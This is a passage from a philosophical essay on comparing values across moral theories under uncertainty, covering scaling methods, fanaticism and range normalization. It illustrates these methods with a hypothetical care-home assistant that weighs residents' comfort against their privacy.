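Two theories may also disagree about how much a shared good is worth. In Tarsney's example, Simone is unsure whether to accept utilitarianism or a view that gives people below some threshold of wellbeing twice the weight of people above it. Helping the badly off may be worth more on the second view than on utilitarianism, or helping the well off may be worth less. For Tarsney, the answer depends on the reason for the double weight. If the reason is an additional value such as fairness, helping the badly off is worth more. If the reason is that people who are doing well can't reasonably demand as much from others, helping them is worth less. If the double weight is a brute fact, he thinks we may still be able to say that a benefit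 to the badly off is worth between one and two times as much on the second view as on utilitarianism.

A range like this can be enough to decide. If Simone is evenly split, she should give 4 units of wellbeing to a badly off person rather than 5 to a well-off one, wherever in the range the true figure lies. If the choice is between 5 units for the badly off person and 7 for the well-off one, she would need to know more.

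Tarsney concedes that comparable theories may be few, but argues that even a few are enough to defeat a general objection to averaging, because incomparable values also arise without moral uncertainty. Someone choosing between fighting in a war of national defence and caring for a sick relative may find the two duties incomparable without doubting either. It would be absurd, he says, to infer from such cases that investors should stop maximizing their expected returns. He suggests averaging within each family of comparable theories and using some other rule, such as a best guess, to choose between families. In the original care home, the two hypotheses share nothing, so an assistant using a best guess would act on comfort and choose plan A, however much privacy might matter.

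### A scale that every theory refers to

Common ground can't set a common scale for theories that differ only in how much everything matters. For example, a theory could rank every option and gamble as utilitarianism does but hold that every gain and loss matters a thousand times as much. If a theory is only a ranking, as the sceptics assume, the two are the same theory. MacAskill and colleagues reject that assumption and hold that theories assign amounts of choice-worthiness on a single universal scale, so one theory can be an amplified version of another.

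An example shows the appeal of this view. Suppose two parents each think that their own child's welfare counts for ten times as much as a stranger's, and both come to believe that everyone's counts equally. The mother now thinks strangers matter as much as she used to think her child did, while the father now thinks his child matters only as much as he used to think strangers did. They rank every option the same way, yet the mother seems to believe that far more is at stake than the father does. If this difference is real, their rankings don't capture everything they believe about value.

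Amplification makes no difference to how either parent should act while they are certain, but it would if they became unsure. Suppose the care home's designers move one percentage point of credence from hypothesis 1 to a version on which comfort matters a thousand times as much. The total weight of comfort rises from 0.72 to 0.71 + 0.01 × 1,000 = 10.71, and plan B is now better only if r is above about 115. Both versions fit the same choices, so the designers could not learn whether the amplified one was true by watching people. They would therefore have to choose their credence in amplified hypotheses with very little to base it on, though I don't think this refutes the universal scale.

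A universal scale would at least settle how to average over uncertainty about r. Suppose the designers think r is equally likely to be 4 or 12. If they know what a comfort point is worth on the universal scale and are unsure only about privacy, they should average the two possible values of privacy, which gives an r of 8, and choose plan B. If they know what privacy is worth and are unsure only about comfort, a comfort point is worth either a quarter or a twelfth as much as privacy. The average is a sixth, so they should use an r of 6 and choose plan A. These are two descriptions of the same uncertainty unless there is a universal scale to make them different beliefs, and even then it is hard to see what evidence would lead a designer to hold one rather than the other.

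### A scale that the agent constructs

Riedener (2019), in *Constructivism about Intertheoretic Comparisons*, accepts the comparisons but denies that they hold independently of the people who make them. On his account, they result from an ideal deliberation, guided by certain epistemic norms, about what one ought to do in light of one's uncertainty. A designer would think about when to sacrifice comfort for privacy, revise her answers until they fitted together, and calculate r from the result. Her r would not have to match any further fact. Riedener thinks this is more parsimonious than some rival accounts, and a universal scale does seem to require an extra kind of fact.

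Norms of deliberation could still rule out some scales. Riedener discusses conservatism, roughly the idea that people should revise their existing beliefs no more than they need to. A designer who has always believed that comfort matters and begins to suspect that privacy matters too would presumably keep assigning comfort the same value.

Jacob Ross suggested in 2006 that we can explain comparisons between theories through their practical implications. Suppose the choice between veal and a veggie wrap matters a hundred times as much on Peter Singer's theory as on traditional morality. For Ross, this means, among other things, that someone torn between the two views should order the wrap if and only if her credence in Singer's theory is above about 1 per cent. Hedden objects that the proposal is circular. The averaging rule is supposed to tell a person what she should do, given her credences,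 but on Ross's proposal she has to know what she should do before she can apply the rule.

Hedden allows that the rule could, more modestly, just make a person's judgements consistent, which is how many decision theorists understand expected utility. He still finds this unsatisfying because people come to ordinary decision theory with plenty of preferences, but he has few if any intuitions about what morally uncertain people should do, except perhaps in extreme cases where one theory is almost certainly true.

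Rough intuitions may be more useful than Hedden suggests. Suppose a designer would switch from plan A to plan B if the privacy hypothesis were probable enough. She can't name the exact threshold, q, but is confident that it is between 5 and 20 per cent. By the formula r = 3(1 − q)/q, her r is between 12 and 57. As Hedden's objection predicts, this calculation doesn't help her choose between A and B, because she already knows that her credence of 28 per cent is enough to choose B. But the same range of r implies that she should give up 4 points of comfort to keep the residents' privacy, a choice she may never have considered. The range is too wide to determine whether she should give up 10.

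Some judgements of this sort seem clear even when the theories are very different. In Tarsney's example, a person evenly split between utilitarianism and Kantianism can push someone in front of a trolley to save another person's life and prevent $1,000 of damage to a third person's car. Killing an innocent person seems more wrong on the Kantian view than preventing the damage to the car is right on the utilitarian view. Anyone who shares this intuition accepts a very loose limit on the exchange rate between the two theories.

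### Averaging over values instead of theories

Jennifer Carr argued in 2020 that an agent can avoid comparing theories by not thinking in terms of theories. A person who wants to do whatever is most valuable may care about value *de dicto*, meaning value as such, whatever it turns out to be. She can divide her credence among hypotheses about how much value each option has. Since all her numbers refer to the same quantity, she can average them as a forecaster averages guesses about tomorrow's temperature.

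Aboodi (2022), in *Normative Uncertainty without Unjustified Value Comparison*, agrees that averaging is unproblematic once all the hypotheses share a unit. He denies that the unit can be justified just by not framing the uncertainty in terms of theories. In his example, Extani doesn't know whether eating fish is permissible, because he can't decide whether to side with W. D. Ross or Peter Singer. He finds a blog where Singer recommends maximizing one function and an old manuscript where Ross recommends maximizing another. Extani is now uncertain between two functions and isn't thinking about theories as such, but he still has no reason to believe the two use the same unit.

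Aboodi contrasts him with Inti, whose uncertainty comes from her own conflicting intuitions. If animal suffering is negligible, she values eating the fish on her plate at 1 and avoiding it at −1. If animal suffering counts as much as human suffering, she values eating it at −6, but avoiding it stays at −1 because the frustration of going without is equally bad either way. With equal credence in the two views, eating averages −2.5 and avoiding averages −1, so she should leave the fish. Aboodi thinks Inti can justify this calculation because she constructed both functions herself and kept the same unit in mind throughout.

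The result depends mostly on her judgement about frustration, though. If she multiplied every value on the second view by anything less than 0.4, eating the fish would have the higher average. Inti's case therefore looks to me like a version of common ground in which one person's intuitions set the scale.

An artificial agent is like Extani if its designers collect hypotheses from different people or from separately trained reward models. It is more like Inti if one team writes all the hypotheses and asks, for each one, how many comfort points privacy would be worth. In that case, r is a judgement that the team can explain and others can challenge.

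### When the uncertainty is about what people want

Facts about people other than their choices may help to set r. Hedden allows that shared biology might support comparisons between people, since two patients who undergo the same painful procedure, protest equally loudly and show similar brain activity are probably suffering about equally. He doubts that moral theories have anything similar. But a resident's distress at a cold room and at an intrusion occur in the same brain. If the assistant's hypotheses are about what distresses her, evidence of how strongly she reacts to each is relevant to r, though it would not show that distress is the right thing to measure.

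Money is a more convenient unit, because people already use it to trade one good against another. One commenter on *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, a post by Armstrong about ways of combining utility functions, proposed giving $1 the same value in every theory. Suppose residents would pay $20 a week for each point of comfort if hypothesis 1 is right, and $100 a week to keep their privacy if hypothesis 2 is right. Then r is 5, and the assistant should choose plan A. If they would pay $200 a week for privacy instead, r would be 10, and the assistant should choose plan B.

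The commenter liked this method because it keeps remote possibilities from controlling the agent's behaviour. Someone pointed out in reply that the value of one more dollar is a local property of a utility function, so two very similar functions could receive very different weights. The response was that an agent's decisions mostly concern local changes anyway.

A more serious objection in the thread is that if an extra dollar does almost no good on some hypothesis, that hypothesis needs an enormous scale factor to make the dollar count as much as it does elsewhere. Suppose an extra dollar buys a twentieth of a comfort point but only a millionth of a resident's privacy, because privacy in a care home depends on how the staff behave. Then r is 50,000 and the assistant chooses plan B. The remedy suggested in the thread was to replace the dollar with a broad basket of resources, such as a sliver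 of everything one owns.

Another suggestion in the thread is that a large weight on a theory with "nothing to gain" from resources may do little harm, because the theory is unlikely to require any. That would be true if the agent only had to divide up resources. But the care-home assistant has to choose between plans, and on the privacy hypothesis plan B is much better than plan A, no matter how little money can do for privacy.

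The commenter later found a further fault, which they called a sign error. Suppose an agent has $100 to divide between health and education, with credence 0.6 that only health matters and 0.4 that only education does. On each hypothesis, the value of the money is the logarithm of the amount spent on the cause that matters. If the agent sets the scale factors so that an extra dollar has the same value on both hypotheses at an even split, it gives $60 to health and $40 to education. An extra dollar then does more good for education, because education has less money. To equalize the values again, the agent has to reduce education's scale factor, which cuts education's share to about $31. After ten rounds, education gets less than $2. The commenter concluded that the method was unsuitable for moral uncertainty but still seemed "a sane approach for value learning". An agent could avoid this problem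 by setting the scale factors only once, but it would then need a reason for choosing one starting point over another.

*Normalising utility as willingness to pay*, another post by Armstrong, also uses payment, but in utility rather than money. Armstrong imagines a player for each utility function, who can give up some utility to move from one outcome to another. The most the player would give up becomes the unit for that function. Armstrong shows that several existing methods fit this description and differ mainly in which two outcomes they use.

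If the care home currently follows plan C, the comfort player would give up at most 5 points to move to the best plan for comfort, and the privacy player would give up at most 1 to move to the best plan for privacy. Dividing each function by its player's maximum gives an r of 5, so the assistant chooses plan A. If the home would otherwise toss a coin between plans C and E, the maximums are 7.5 and 0.5, so r is 15 and the assistant chooses plan B.

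One commenter asked what it means to "pay" utility, and another explained that a player accepts something bad outside the game to get a better result inside it. This payment measures how important the game is to each player compared with everything else that player values, but it doesn't convert one player's utility into the other's. The proposal treats the two payments as equal because it needs a common measure. To find out whether they are equal, the players would have to give up something that matters to both of them, which would again mean using money, or perhaps time or effort.

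Designers can also ask the people affected when to switch from plan A to plan B. A woman about to move into the home may not know whether she will mind a lack of comfort or a lack of privacy. Her answer has a better claim to settle r than the designers' own, because she has to live with the plan.

It is harder to ask this of someone who already knows what she wants. A resident who cares only about privacy can try to imagine caring only about comfort. But she would be imagining someone very unlike herself, and the designers would again be comparing the utilities of two different people. Even an unsure resident might give answers that conflict with what she would pay. If her prices imply an r of 5 and her choices under uncertainty imply an r of 9, the assistant should choose plan A based on her prices but plan B based on her choices. I would give priority to her choices, because they concern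 the situation the assistant is actually in. Her prices help only if a dollar matters equally to her on both hypotheses.

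## How one high-stakes hypothesis can dominate the decision

With a credence of 0.28 in the privacy hypothesis, the care-home assistant chose plan B once r was above about 7.71. Suppose new records convince the designers that residents care almost entirely about comfort, so they cut that credence to 0.001. By the same calculation as before, plan B is now better if

r > 0.999 × 3 / 0.001 = 2,997.

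If someone has scored privacy as either 0 or 3,000, the assistant will give up 3 points of comfort for a hypothesis it considers 99.9 per cent likely to be false.

The effect has an exact definition. Let sᵢ be the spread of hypothesis i, meaning the gap between the best and worst available options on that hypothesis, after scaling. Hypothesis i dominates the decision if

pᵢsᵢ > the sum of pⱼsⱼ over all the other hypotheses.

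Moving from the worst option on hypothesis i to the best adds pᵢsᵢ to the average, and the other hypotheses together can't reduce the average by that much. The agent will therefore never choose the option that is worst on the dominant hypothesis, however good it is on the others. If A and B were the only plans, the spread would be 3 for comfort and r for privacy, and privacy would dominate if r were above 2,997. With all five plans, the spread for comfort is 10 and the threshold is 9,990. Above that, the assistant would prefer even plan E, which has no comfort, to plan A.

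Spread is separate from the agent's uncertainty about which hypothesis is true. This assistant is nearly certain of the comfort hypothesis, yet the privacy hypothesis can still dominate. A hypothesis that values every plan at a billion has zero spread and therefore no influence, however probable it is. If all the plans were equally comfortable, the privacy hypothesis would determine the choice at any credence above zero. This would be unobjectionable, because the choice would sacrifice no comfort. The worrying case is fanaticism, in which a hypothesis with a tiny credence determines the decision, at a loss on the other hypotheses, because its claimed stakes are enormous.

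### Creating people and telling lies

Armstrong's *Intertheoretic utility comparison* describes an agent who is nearly sure of average utilitarianism, has a little credence in total utilitarianism, and can create people in an otherwise empty universe. Suppose the credences are 0.99 and 0.01, and the choice is between one person with a utility of 10 and a thousand people with a utility of 1 each. The first option has an expected value of 0.99 × 10 + 0.01 × 10 = 10, and the second has an expected value of 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 1,000 = 10.99. Maximising expected value therefore means creating the thousand people, although the agent is 99 per cent sure that this is much worse.

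Armstrong then adds a third theory, "exponential" utilitarianism, which multiplies average utility by two to the power of the population, and an option with ten thousand people. If each of them has a utility of 0.1, that option is worth 0.1 × 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ on the new theory, or about 2 × 10³⁰⁰⁹. Any credence in exponential utilitarianism above 10⁻³⁰⁰⁹ is enough for that option to be chosen.

That result depends on using the formula's raw numbers. Dividing every value on the exponential theory by 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ makes it agree with average utilitarianism about the value of the world of ten thousand people. The rescaled theory still ranks every option and gamble as the original does, but its values for the three options span only 0.1, so a small credence in it makes almost no difference to the decision.

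In the second case, from *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, a person is 99.9999 per cent sure of utilitarianism and has 0.0001 per cent credence in a near-absolutist view, on which lying is wrong unless it brings a benefit as great as saving 10¹⁰⁰ lives. The natural way to compare the views is to assume that a life is worth the same on both and that the near-absolutist view adds an extremely strong reason against lying. A lie that saves N lives then has an expected value of about N − 10⁻⁶ × 10¹⁰⁰, or N − 10⁹⁴, so she should let billions of people die rather than tell it.

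Here the ratio of 10¹⁰⁰ lives to one lie is part of the near-absolutist view, and rescaling the view doesn't change it. But the ratio doesn't determine how the badness of a lie or the value of a life on this view compares with the same quantity on utilitarianism. Suppose that on utilitarianism a lie is as bad as losing a hundredth of a life. If the views agree about the badness of lying instead of the value of a life, saving a life is worth almost nothing on the near-absolutist view, and she should lie to save even one person.

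MacAskill and colleagues discuss a fully absolutist version of the case, in which Doug can save ten lives by lying. They find it more plausible that utilitarianism and absolutism agree about the value of a life, but suggest that Doug should give some credence to each way of comparing the theories. Doing the same in the near-absolutist case means splitting utilitarianism into two versions. In the second, a lie is as bad as it is for the near-absolutist, so a life is worth 10¹⁰² of the original units. Lying to save ten people then gains about 10¹⁰³ units, and a credence of just over one in a billion in this version is enough to outweigh the near-absolutist's objection. This gives a sensible verdict, but only because one improbable hypothesis with enormous stakes outweighs another.

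### When the expected stakes have no finite value

With infinitely many hypotheses, the average can fail to exist. Suppose hypothesis n has a credence of 2⁻ⁿ, for n = 1, 2, 3, …, so that the credences sum to one, and a spread of 2ⁿ. Each hypothesis then contributes 2⁻ⁿ × 2ⁿ = 1 to the expected stakes, and 1 + 1 + 1 + … has no finite value. The same sum appears in the St Petersburg paradox, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces to a 1713 letter by Nicolas Bernoulli. In the paradox, a coin is tossed until it lands heads, and the player receives 2ⁿ dollars if that happens on toss n. The reply that each extra dollar matters less to a rich player doesn't help when the payoffs are already utilities.

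The agent's choice may then depend on the order in which it lists its hypotheses. Suppose that on hypothesis n, option X is better than option Y by 2ⁿ/n if n is odd and worse by 2ⁿ/n if n is even. Weighting these differences by the credences gives the series 1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + …, which adds up to about 0.69, so X looks better. If the agent instead takes nine even-numbered hypotheses after each odd-numbered one, the same terms add up to about −0.41, and Y looks better. Harris Nover and Alan Hájek used this series in 2004 for a gamble they called the Pasadena game, which has no expected value.

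An agent is likely to meet this problem if it has a simplicity prior, which halves a hypothesis's starting credence for every extra bit needed to write it down. Very large numbers can have very short descriptions, so this prior is a poor safeguard against extravagant hypotheses. For example, if the hypotheses are that privacy is worth 10ⁿ comfort points, a standard code writes n in about 2 log₂ n bits. The credence then falls roughly as 1/n², while the stakes grow tenfold each time n rises by 1. The product of the two is about 10⁸ when n is 10 and 2.5 × 10¹⁷ when n is 20, and it keeps growing, so the expected value of r is infinite.

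The same prior includes hypotheses on which privacy has a fixed value and comfort is worth 10ⁿ units of it. One group of hypotheses therefore gives plan A an infinite expected advantage and another gives plan B one, and the agent can't subtract one infinity from the other. Watching the residents wouldn't help much, because their choices can't reveal n. Evidence that they prefer comfort might divide the credence of every privacy hypothesis by a million, but the expected advantage from those hypotheses would still be infinite.

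If an option can have infinite value, two hypotheses are enough to make the averaging rule fail. In Doug's case, an absolutist theory might count lying as infinitely wrong, so any credence in it gives the lie an expected value of minus infinity. But Doug should also have some credence in a theory on which failing to save the ten people is infinitely wrong. MacAskill and colleagues conclude that the rule cannot handle infinite stakes, because every option has some chance of being infinitely right and some chance of being infinitely wrong.

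Jacob Ross suggested that a reasonable person would give such theories zero or infinitesimal credence. MacAskill and colleagues reply that this is overconfident. If one's credence is zero, no evidence can change one's mind, yet it should make some difference if all one's intellectual peers came to accept absolutism after long reflection. Number systems in which infinities can be added and subtracted do let the agent rank its options again. But Baker (2024) points out in *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism* that any ordinary chance of an infinite gain then outweighs every finite gain, so the result is still fanatical.

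### The case for accepting the result

Small chances of very large losses should often decide what we do. Before the first atomic test, the physicist Edward Teller raised the possibility that the explosion would ignite the atmosphere and destroy the planet. Until physicists had done the calculations, that improbable hypothesis would have outweighed everything else in a decision about the test. MacAskill and colleagues say it would have been absurd to respond by lowering the estimate of how bad the end of the world would be. They treat moral theories the same way, and think an averaging rule is meant to let high stakes outweigh low probability. They say someone unsure whether creating new people has value should give existing people the same value under both views. Because the trillions who might live in future far outnumber the billions now alive, total utilitarianism then dominates most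 decisions about the long term, even at a very small credence.

The strongest arguments for this attitude are about gambles in general. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, imagine that you have a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999, then for one that gives a hundred years with probability 0.999². Each further exchange also multiplies the prize by ten and reduces its probability by 0.1 per cent. You die that night after making 50,000 exchanges, which left you with less than one chance in 10²¹ of living another 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years.

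One can accept every exchange, which Beckstead and Thomas call recklessness. One can refuse one of them, passing up an arbitrarily large gain to avoid a tiny extra risk, which they call timidity. Or one can give up transitivity and hold that each ticket is better than the one before but the last isn't better than the first. Beckstead and Thomas find the first two responses implausible and aren't inclined towards the third. If expected value is the right rule, the choice between recklessness and timidity depends on whether value has an upper limit.

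They also argue that an agent who handles uncertainty about value with expected utility must be reckless if it has any credence in recklessness. A simple version of the argument applies to utility functions. Suppose an agent has 99.9 per cent credence in functions whose values stay between 0 and 10, and 0.1 per cent in one with no upper limit. Multiplying the unlimited function by 0.001 still leaves it without an upper limit, so the weighted average has no upper limit either.

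*In defense of fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2020) goes further and argues that recklessness, which it calls fanaticism, is correct. Wilkinson defines fanaticism as the view that, for any probability above zero and any modest value v, there is some value V so large that a gamble with that probability of V and nothing otherwise is better than v for certain. His example is a donor with $2,000 who can either prevent one death from malaria or fund research with a tiny chance of allowing infinitely many blissful lives in the distant future. He argues that anyone who rejects fanaticism must turn down attractive trade-offs like the devil's, and must either rank gambles with the same structure inconsistently or be absurdly sensitive to tiny differences in probability. Their rankings, he says, will also depend on events they can't affect, such as what happened in ancient Egypt, and will often differ from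 the rankings they already know they would adopt if they learned more.

Wilkinson answers the objection that fanaticism is unbelievable by arguing that people have poor intuitions about small probabilities. In one study, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a false-positive rate of 1 in 100 as on evidence with a rate of 1 in 1,000,000. This is a good reason to distrust a feeling that two small probabilities are equivalent. It is weaker support for letting a person die in exchange for one chance in 10¹⁰⁰, since jurors' mistakes about fingerprints don't show whether that trade is right.

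### Real stakes and accidents of scale

Someone can accept all of these arguments without letting exponential utilitarianism dominate their decisions. In the devil's offers and Wilkinson's donation, the large and small prizes are amounts of the same good, measured on one scale. The arguments concern how to trade probability against value once that scale exists, so they don't justify comparing 2 × 10³⁰⁰⁹ from one theory with 10 from another.

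If we find r from the care home designer's choices, an r of 2,997 means that she would switch to plan B at a credence of exactly 0.001. Privacy will then decide between A and B at that credence only if she has already judged that it should. She might have a good reason, such as a slight chance that an intrusion would cause a resident lasting trauma. But if the 3,000 came from a data file in which someone had scored privacy in different units, nobody made that judgement, and the assistant is sacrificing the residents' comfort because of a choice of units.

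Makins traces swamping to the way these rules assign values to options. He would replace the value a theory assigns to an option with how much the agent desires that option, supposing the theory is true. Supposing exponential utilitarianism were true, few people would want the ten thousand lives 10³⁰⁰⁰ times as much as they had ever wanted anything. For an artificial agent, someone else would have to determine how strong these desires are, presumably the designers or the people the agent serves.

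### Putting a limit on utilities

When the stakes are real, a better choice of units won't prevent fanaticism, so something else has to. MacAskill and colleagues expect that whatever prevents it under ordinary uncertainty will also prevent it under moral uncertainty. Baker tests this claim against several proposals, beginning with upper and lower limits on utility.

Requiring every candidate utility function to be bounded would rule out some plausible theories. On total utilitarianism, adding another happy person always improves the world by the same amount, so total value has no upper limit. Baker agrees with Bradley Monton that the welfare of one more orphan matters no less when there are already many others. Ruling out such theories would be the overconfidence that MacAskill and colleagues object to in Ross.

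Limiting each utility function separately wouldn't be enough. A privacy function that scores outcomes as 0 or r is bounded for any r, but it still dominates the decision when r exceeds 2,997. To prevent this, the designers need a single limit for all the hypotheses in a common unit, and setting one requires them to assume something about r. If they decided that privacy could be worth at most 100 comfort points, a credence of 0.001 would contribute at most 0.1 to the average, and plan A would win easily. The expected stakes would also be finite under any prior.

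The other approach is to leave the theories unchanged and pass their values through a function that levels off. Baker uses U(x) = 100 · tanh(x/100), which is close to x for small values and stays between −100 and 100. He applies it to a choice between two options, with 0.99999 credence in a moderate theory and 0.00001 in a fanatical one. The first option is worth 10 on the moderate theory and 5 on the fanatical one, and the second is worth 5 and 1,000,000, respectively. Without the transformation, the credence-weighted averages are about 10 and 15, so the second option ranks higher. With it, they are about 9.97 and 5, so the first ranks higher.

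The drawback is that large differences in stakes disappear near the limit. In another of Baker's examples, the first option is worth 100,000 according to a theory with 0.49 credence, and the second is worth 10,000 according to its rival, with 0.51 credence. Each option is worth nothing according to the other theory. The function turns both large values into almost exactly 100, so the agent chooses the second option, by 51 to 49, even though ten times as much was at stake on a theory it considered nearly as likely.

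Wilkinson's point about ancient Egypt applies here too. Suppose an agent applies Baker's function to the total value of the world and must choose between 10 more units for certain and a 35 per cent chance of 30 more. If the world contains nothing of value yet, the gamble is better, with an expected utility of 10.2 against 9.97. If the world already contains 200 units, the sure thing is better, because it adds 0.64 to expected utility and the gamble adds 0.56. The agent would therefore have to study history before it could choose, even though neither option could change the past.

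Baker adds that someone who takes moral uncertainty seriously should also be unsure whether to use a function like this. If she handles that uncertainty by averaging too, fanaticism may return one level up, because the stakes are far higher under the rule without a limit. He mentions one way out, which is to deny that there are further rules for people who don't know the right decision theory. On this view, they should follow the right one whether or not they know which it is.

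### Ignoring small credences

An agent could instead treat every credence below some threshold as zero. This rule is simple to program, but it has the same fault as acting on one's favourite theory. Suppose the threshold is 0.0015 and the privacy hypothesis has a credence of 0.002, so the agent considers it. If the designers then split it into two equally likely versions, one about locked doors and one about medical records, each has a credence of 0.001 and the agent ignores both. A threshold also removes protection against real dangers. Baker cites Yoaav Isaacs's objection that the agent would value a gamble with a tiny chance of doom and a near-certainty of a penny as highly as a free penny.

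A more principled version excludes hypotheses that you know to be false, even if your credence in them isn't quite zero. This handles Pascal's mugger, a stranger who promises astronomical benefits in return for your wallet, well, since you presumably know he is lying. Baker argues that we don't know high-stakes moral theories to be false in this way. He is especially concerned with amplified theories, which raise the stakes without changing the ranking of options. An amplified theory and the original imply the same verdicts for the same reasons and are equally simple, so hardly anything except raw intuition could show that the amplified one is false.

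Giving small credences less weight without ignoring them only moves the threshold. In Lara Buchak's theory of risk, which Baker also considers, a cautious agent might square the probability of doing better than the worst case. In the care home example, with privacy scored as 0 or r and its credence at 0.001, this raises the value of r at which the assistant switches to plan B from 2,997 to about 2.98 million. If the designers instead score privacy as −r when a plan violates it and 0 when a plan keeps it, a large r makes plan A risky. The same rule then lowers the switching point from 2,997 to about 1,498, even though the two ways of scoring privacy are equivalent under plain averaging.

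### Rescaling the hypotheses

The remaining proposal is to give hypotheses with equal credence equal influence by rescaling each one's values to have the same range or the same variance. The designers' original units then make no difference, and neither does amplification. *Statistical normalization methods* offers this partly as a defence against fanaticism, but acknowledges the objection that theories, unlike people, cannot be treated unfairly, so if little is at stake on some theory, the calculation should presumably reflect that.

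Baker illustrates the objection with an agent evenly split between Peter Singer's demanding view of our duties to the poor and Dudeism, a religion based on the film *The Big Lebowski* that mainly teaches people to take it easy. She should surely spend much more of her time and money on the poor than on bowling. But Baker says rescaling gives the two outlooks equal weight. He concludes that the averaging rule can't be both sensitive to stakes and safe from fanaticism, and that a different kind of rule may do better.

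He also considers accepting fanaticism. The most urgent research would then be finding and assessing theories with ever higher stakes, which would soon lead from philosophy into comparative religion and mysticism. An assistant built on the same principle might neglect the care home while it searched for hypotheses under which the choice of plan mattered infinitely.

Baker's dilemma is hardest to escape when a common scale exists and the stakes on it are enormous, as they might be for future generations. Where no common scale exists, as sceptics say of comfort and privacy, there is no real difference in stakes for rescaling to suppress. The designers of the care-home assistant still have to pick a value of r, and giving each hypothesis an equal say at least gives them a reason for their choice that doesn't depend on who scored privacy out of ten.

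## Equalizing the best and worst outcomes

Range normalization is the simplest way to give hypotheses an equal say. It treats the best option as equally good on every hypothesis and the worst option as equally bad. The agent replaces each candidate utility function uᵢ with

nᵢ(x) = (uᵢ(x) − minᵢ) / (maxᵢ − minᵢ),

where maxᵢ and minᵢ are the utilities of the best and worst options on hypothesis i. Every function then runs from 0 to 1. Only the division affects the choice, and it gives hypothesis i a scale factor of 1/(maxᵢ − minᵢ). The agent leaves out any hypothesis that rates all options equally, since the formula would then divide by zero.

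Across the five care-home plans, comfort runs from 0 to 10 and privacy from 0 to 1. Equalizing these ranges makes keeping the residents' privacy count for as much as 10 comfort points, so r is 10, above the threshold of 7.71. The assistant chooses plan B, which averages 0.72 × 0.7 + 0.28 × 1 = 0.784, against 0.72 for plan A. Scoring privacy from 0 to 3,000 instead would not change this choice. If the assistant's credence in the privacy hypothesis fell to 0.001, it would choose plan A, which would average 0.999, against about 0.700 for plan B.

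### The zero-one rule

Economists call this the zero-one rule. It goes back at least to a 1959 paper by Isbell, and its supporters have usually defended it as a fair way to compare people. Hausman (1995), in *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, argued for it without appealing to fairness. He was criticizing the theory that a person's wellbeing consists in how far her preferences are satisfied. On that theory, he argued, two people at the bottom of their rankings must be equally badly off, because neither has any preference satisfied.

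He made a similar argument about the best outcomes. Suppose Ira and Jill each have exactly what they most want. Jill's preferences then change to match Ira's, and she still has exactly what she most wants. By this theory, the change makes her no better or worse off. She and Ira now have the same preferences, fully satisfied, so they must be equally well off, and they must have been equally well off before the change too. If everyone's best outcomes have the same utility, everyone's worst outcomes do too, and utility is bounded, the von Neumann–Morgenstern construction determines the utilities in between.

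Hausman did not think people should use the zero-one rule. It implies that someone who is good at imagining bliss is worse off than a less imaginative person in the same circumstances, because her actual life falls further short of the best she can imagine. He took such results as a reason to reject the preference theory of wellbeing. In *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons: A Critical Note*, Weintraub (1996) replied that Hausman's arguments for the rule fail, and that his standard for a theory of wellbeing would also undermine other plausible theories.

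Even if Hausman is right about people, his argument doesn't support an r of 10. His scale covers everything a person has ever conceived of, and plan A is presumably not the most comfortable home anyone can imagine. His argument also depends on utility being only a position in a ranking, but designers who ask how much privacy matters compared with comfort are asking about more than rank.

### Relative utilitarianism

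Adding up everyone's utilities after range normalization is called relative utilitarianism. In *Relative Utilitarianism*, Dhillon and Mertens (1999) derived it from weakened versions of the axioms in Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem, which shows that no method of combining people's rankings meets a few reasonable conditions. One of these conditions, independence of irrelevant alternatives, requires society's ranking of two options to depend only on how individuals rank those two. This rules out considering the strength of people's preferences between them, which can only be determined by comparing both with other options. Dhillon and Mertens mainly removed the requirement that society ignore the strength of preferences, and relative utilitarianism was then the only rule that satisfied all the axioms.

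A drawback of this rule is that an option nobody will choose can affect the result. Suppose the designers learn that residents would mind the discomfort of plan E less than expected, and raise its comfort score from 0 to 5. The range for comfort falls from 10 to 5, so r falls to 5 and the assistant switches from plan B to plan A, even though the scores of those two plans have not changed. A commenter on Armstrong's *Intertheoretic utility comparison* had this kind of case in mind when complaining that the rule gives overwhelming weight to theories that "happen to not care about anything bad happening".

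Karni and Weymark (2024), in *Impartiality and Relative Utilitarianism*, give a derivation that is easier to follow. It starts from Harsanyi's theorem, which makes society's utility a weighted sum but leaves the weights open. They match each option to an equally good gamble between a person's best and worst outcomes, and measure how strongly she prefers one option to another by the difference between the two gambles' chances of the best outcome. On the comfort hypothesis, plan B is as good as a gamble with a 70 per cent chance of plan A, the best outcome, and a 30 per cent chance of plan E, the worst, so the strength of the preference for A over B is 1 − 0.7 = 0.3.

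Their additional axiom, impartiality, concerns two people who disagree about two lotteries while everyone else is indifferent. If the two preferences are equally strong, society must be indifferent too. With a strength of s on each side, w₁s − w₂s = 0, so the weights are equal. In the care home, comfort favours A over E with a strength of 1, and privacy favours E over A just as strongly. An assistant with equal credence in the two hypotheses would have to be indifferent between A and E, which makes r equal to 10. To allow for the actual credences, one can imagine 25 residents, of whom 18 care only about comfort and 7 only about privacy.

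The 0-to-1 scale in this proof comes from how strength is measured. If the designers measured strength as a fraction of the gap between the average plan and the best one, the same steps would give equal weights on that scale instead, and r would not be 10. Karni and Weymark acknowledge that treating their measure of strength as comparable between people is a normative judgement, and they don't claim it is the only possible measure.

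In *Revealed Relative Utilitarianism*, Börgers and Choo (2017) looked instead at a planner's own choices. Suppose she can raise one person's chance of their best outcome and lower their chance of the worst by the same amount, but only by making the reverse change for someone else. The trades she would accept show how she weighs the two people. Börgers and Choo proposed three axioms for these exchange rates and showed that only relative utilitarianism satisfies them. An assistant's designers would have reason to use the resulting r only if they accepted such axioms.

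### Lockhart's principle and Sophie's lie

Ted Lockhart brought the rule into moral philosophy in 2000 as the Principle of Equity among Moral Theories. In any situation, an agent should treat the theories' most right actions as equally right, and do the same for their least right actions. According to MacAskill and colleagues, he described this as "a principle of fair competition among moral theories" and compared it to an election, where every ballot counts equally however strongly the voters feel.

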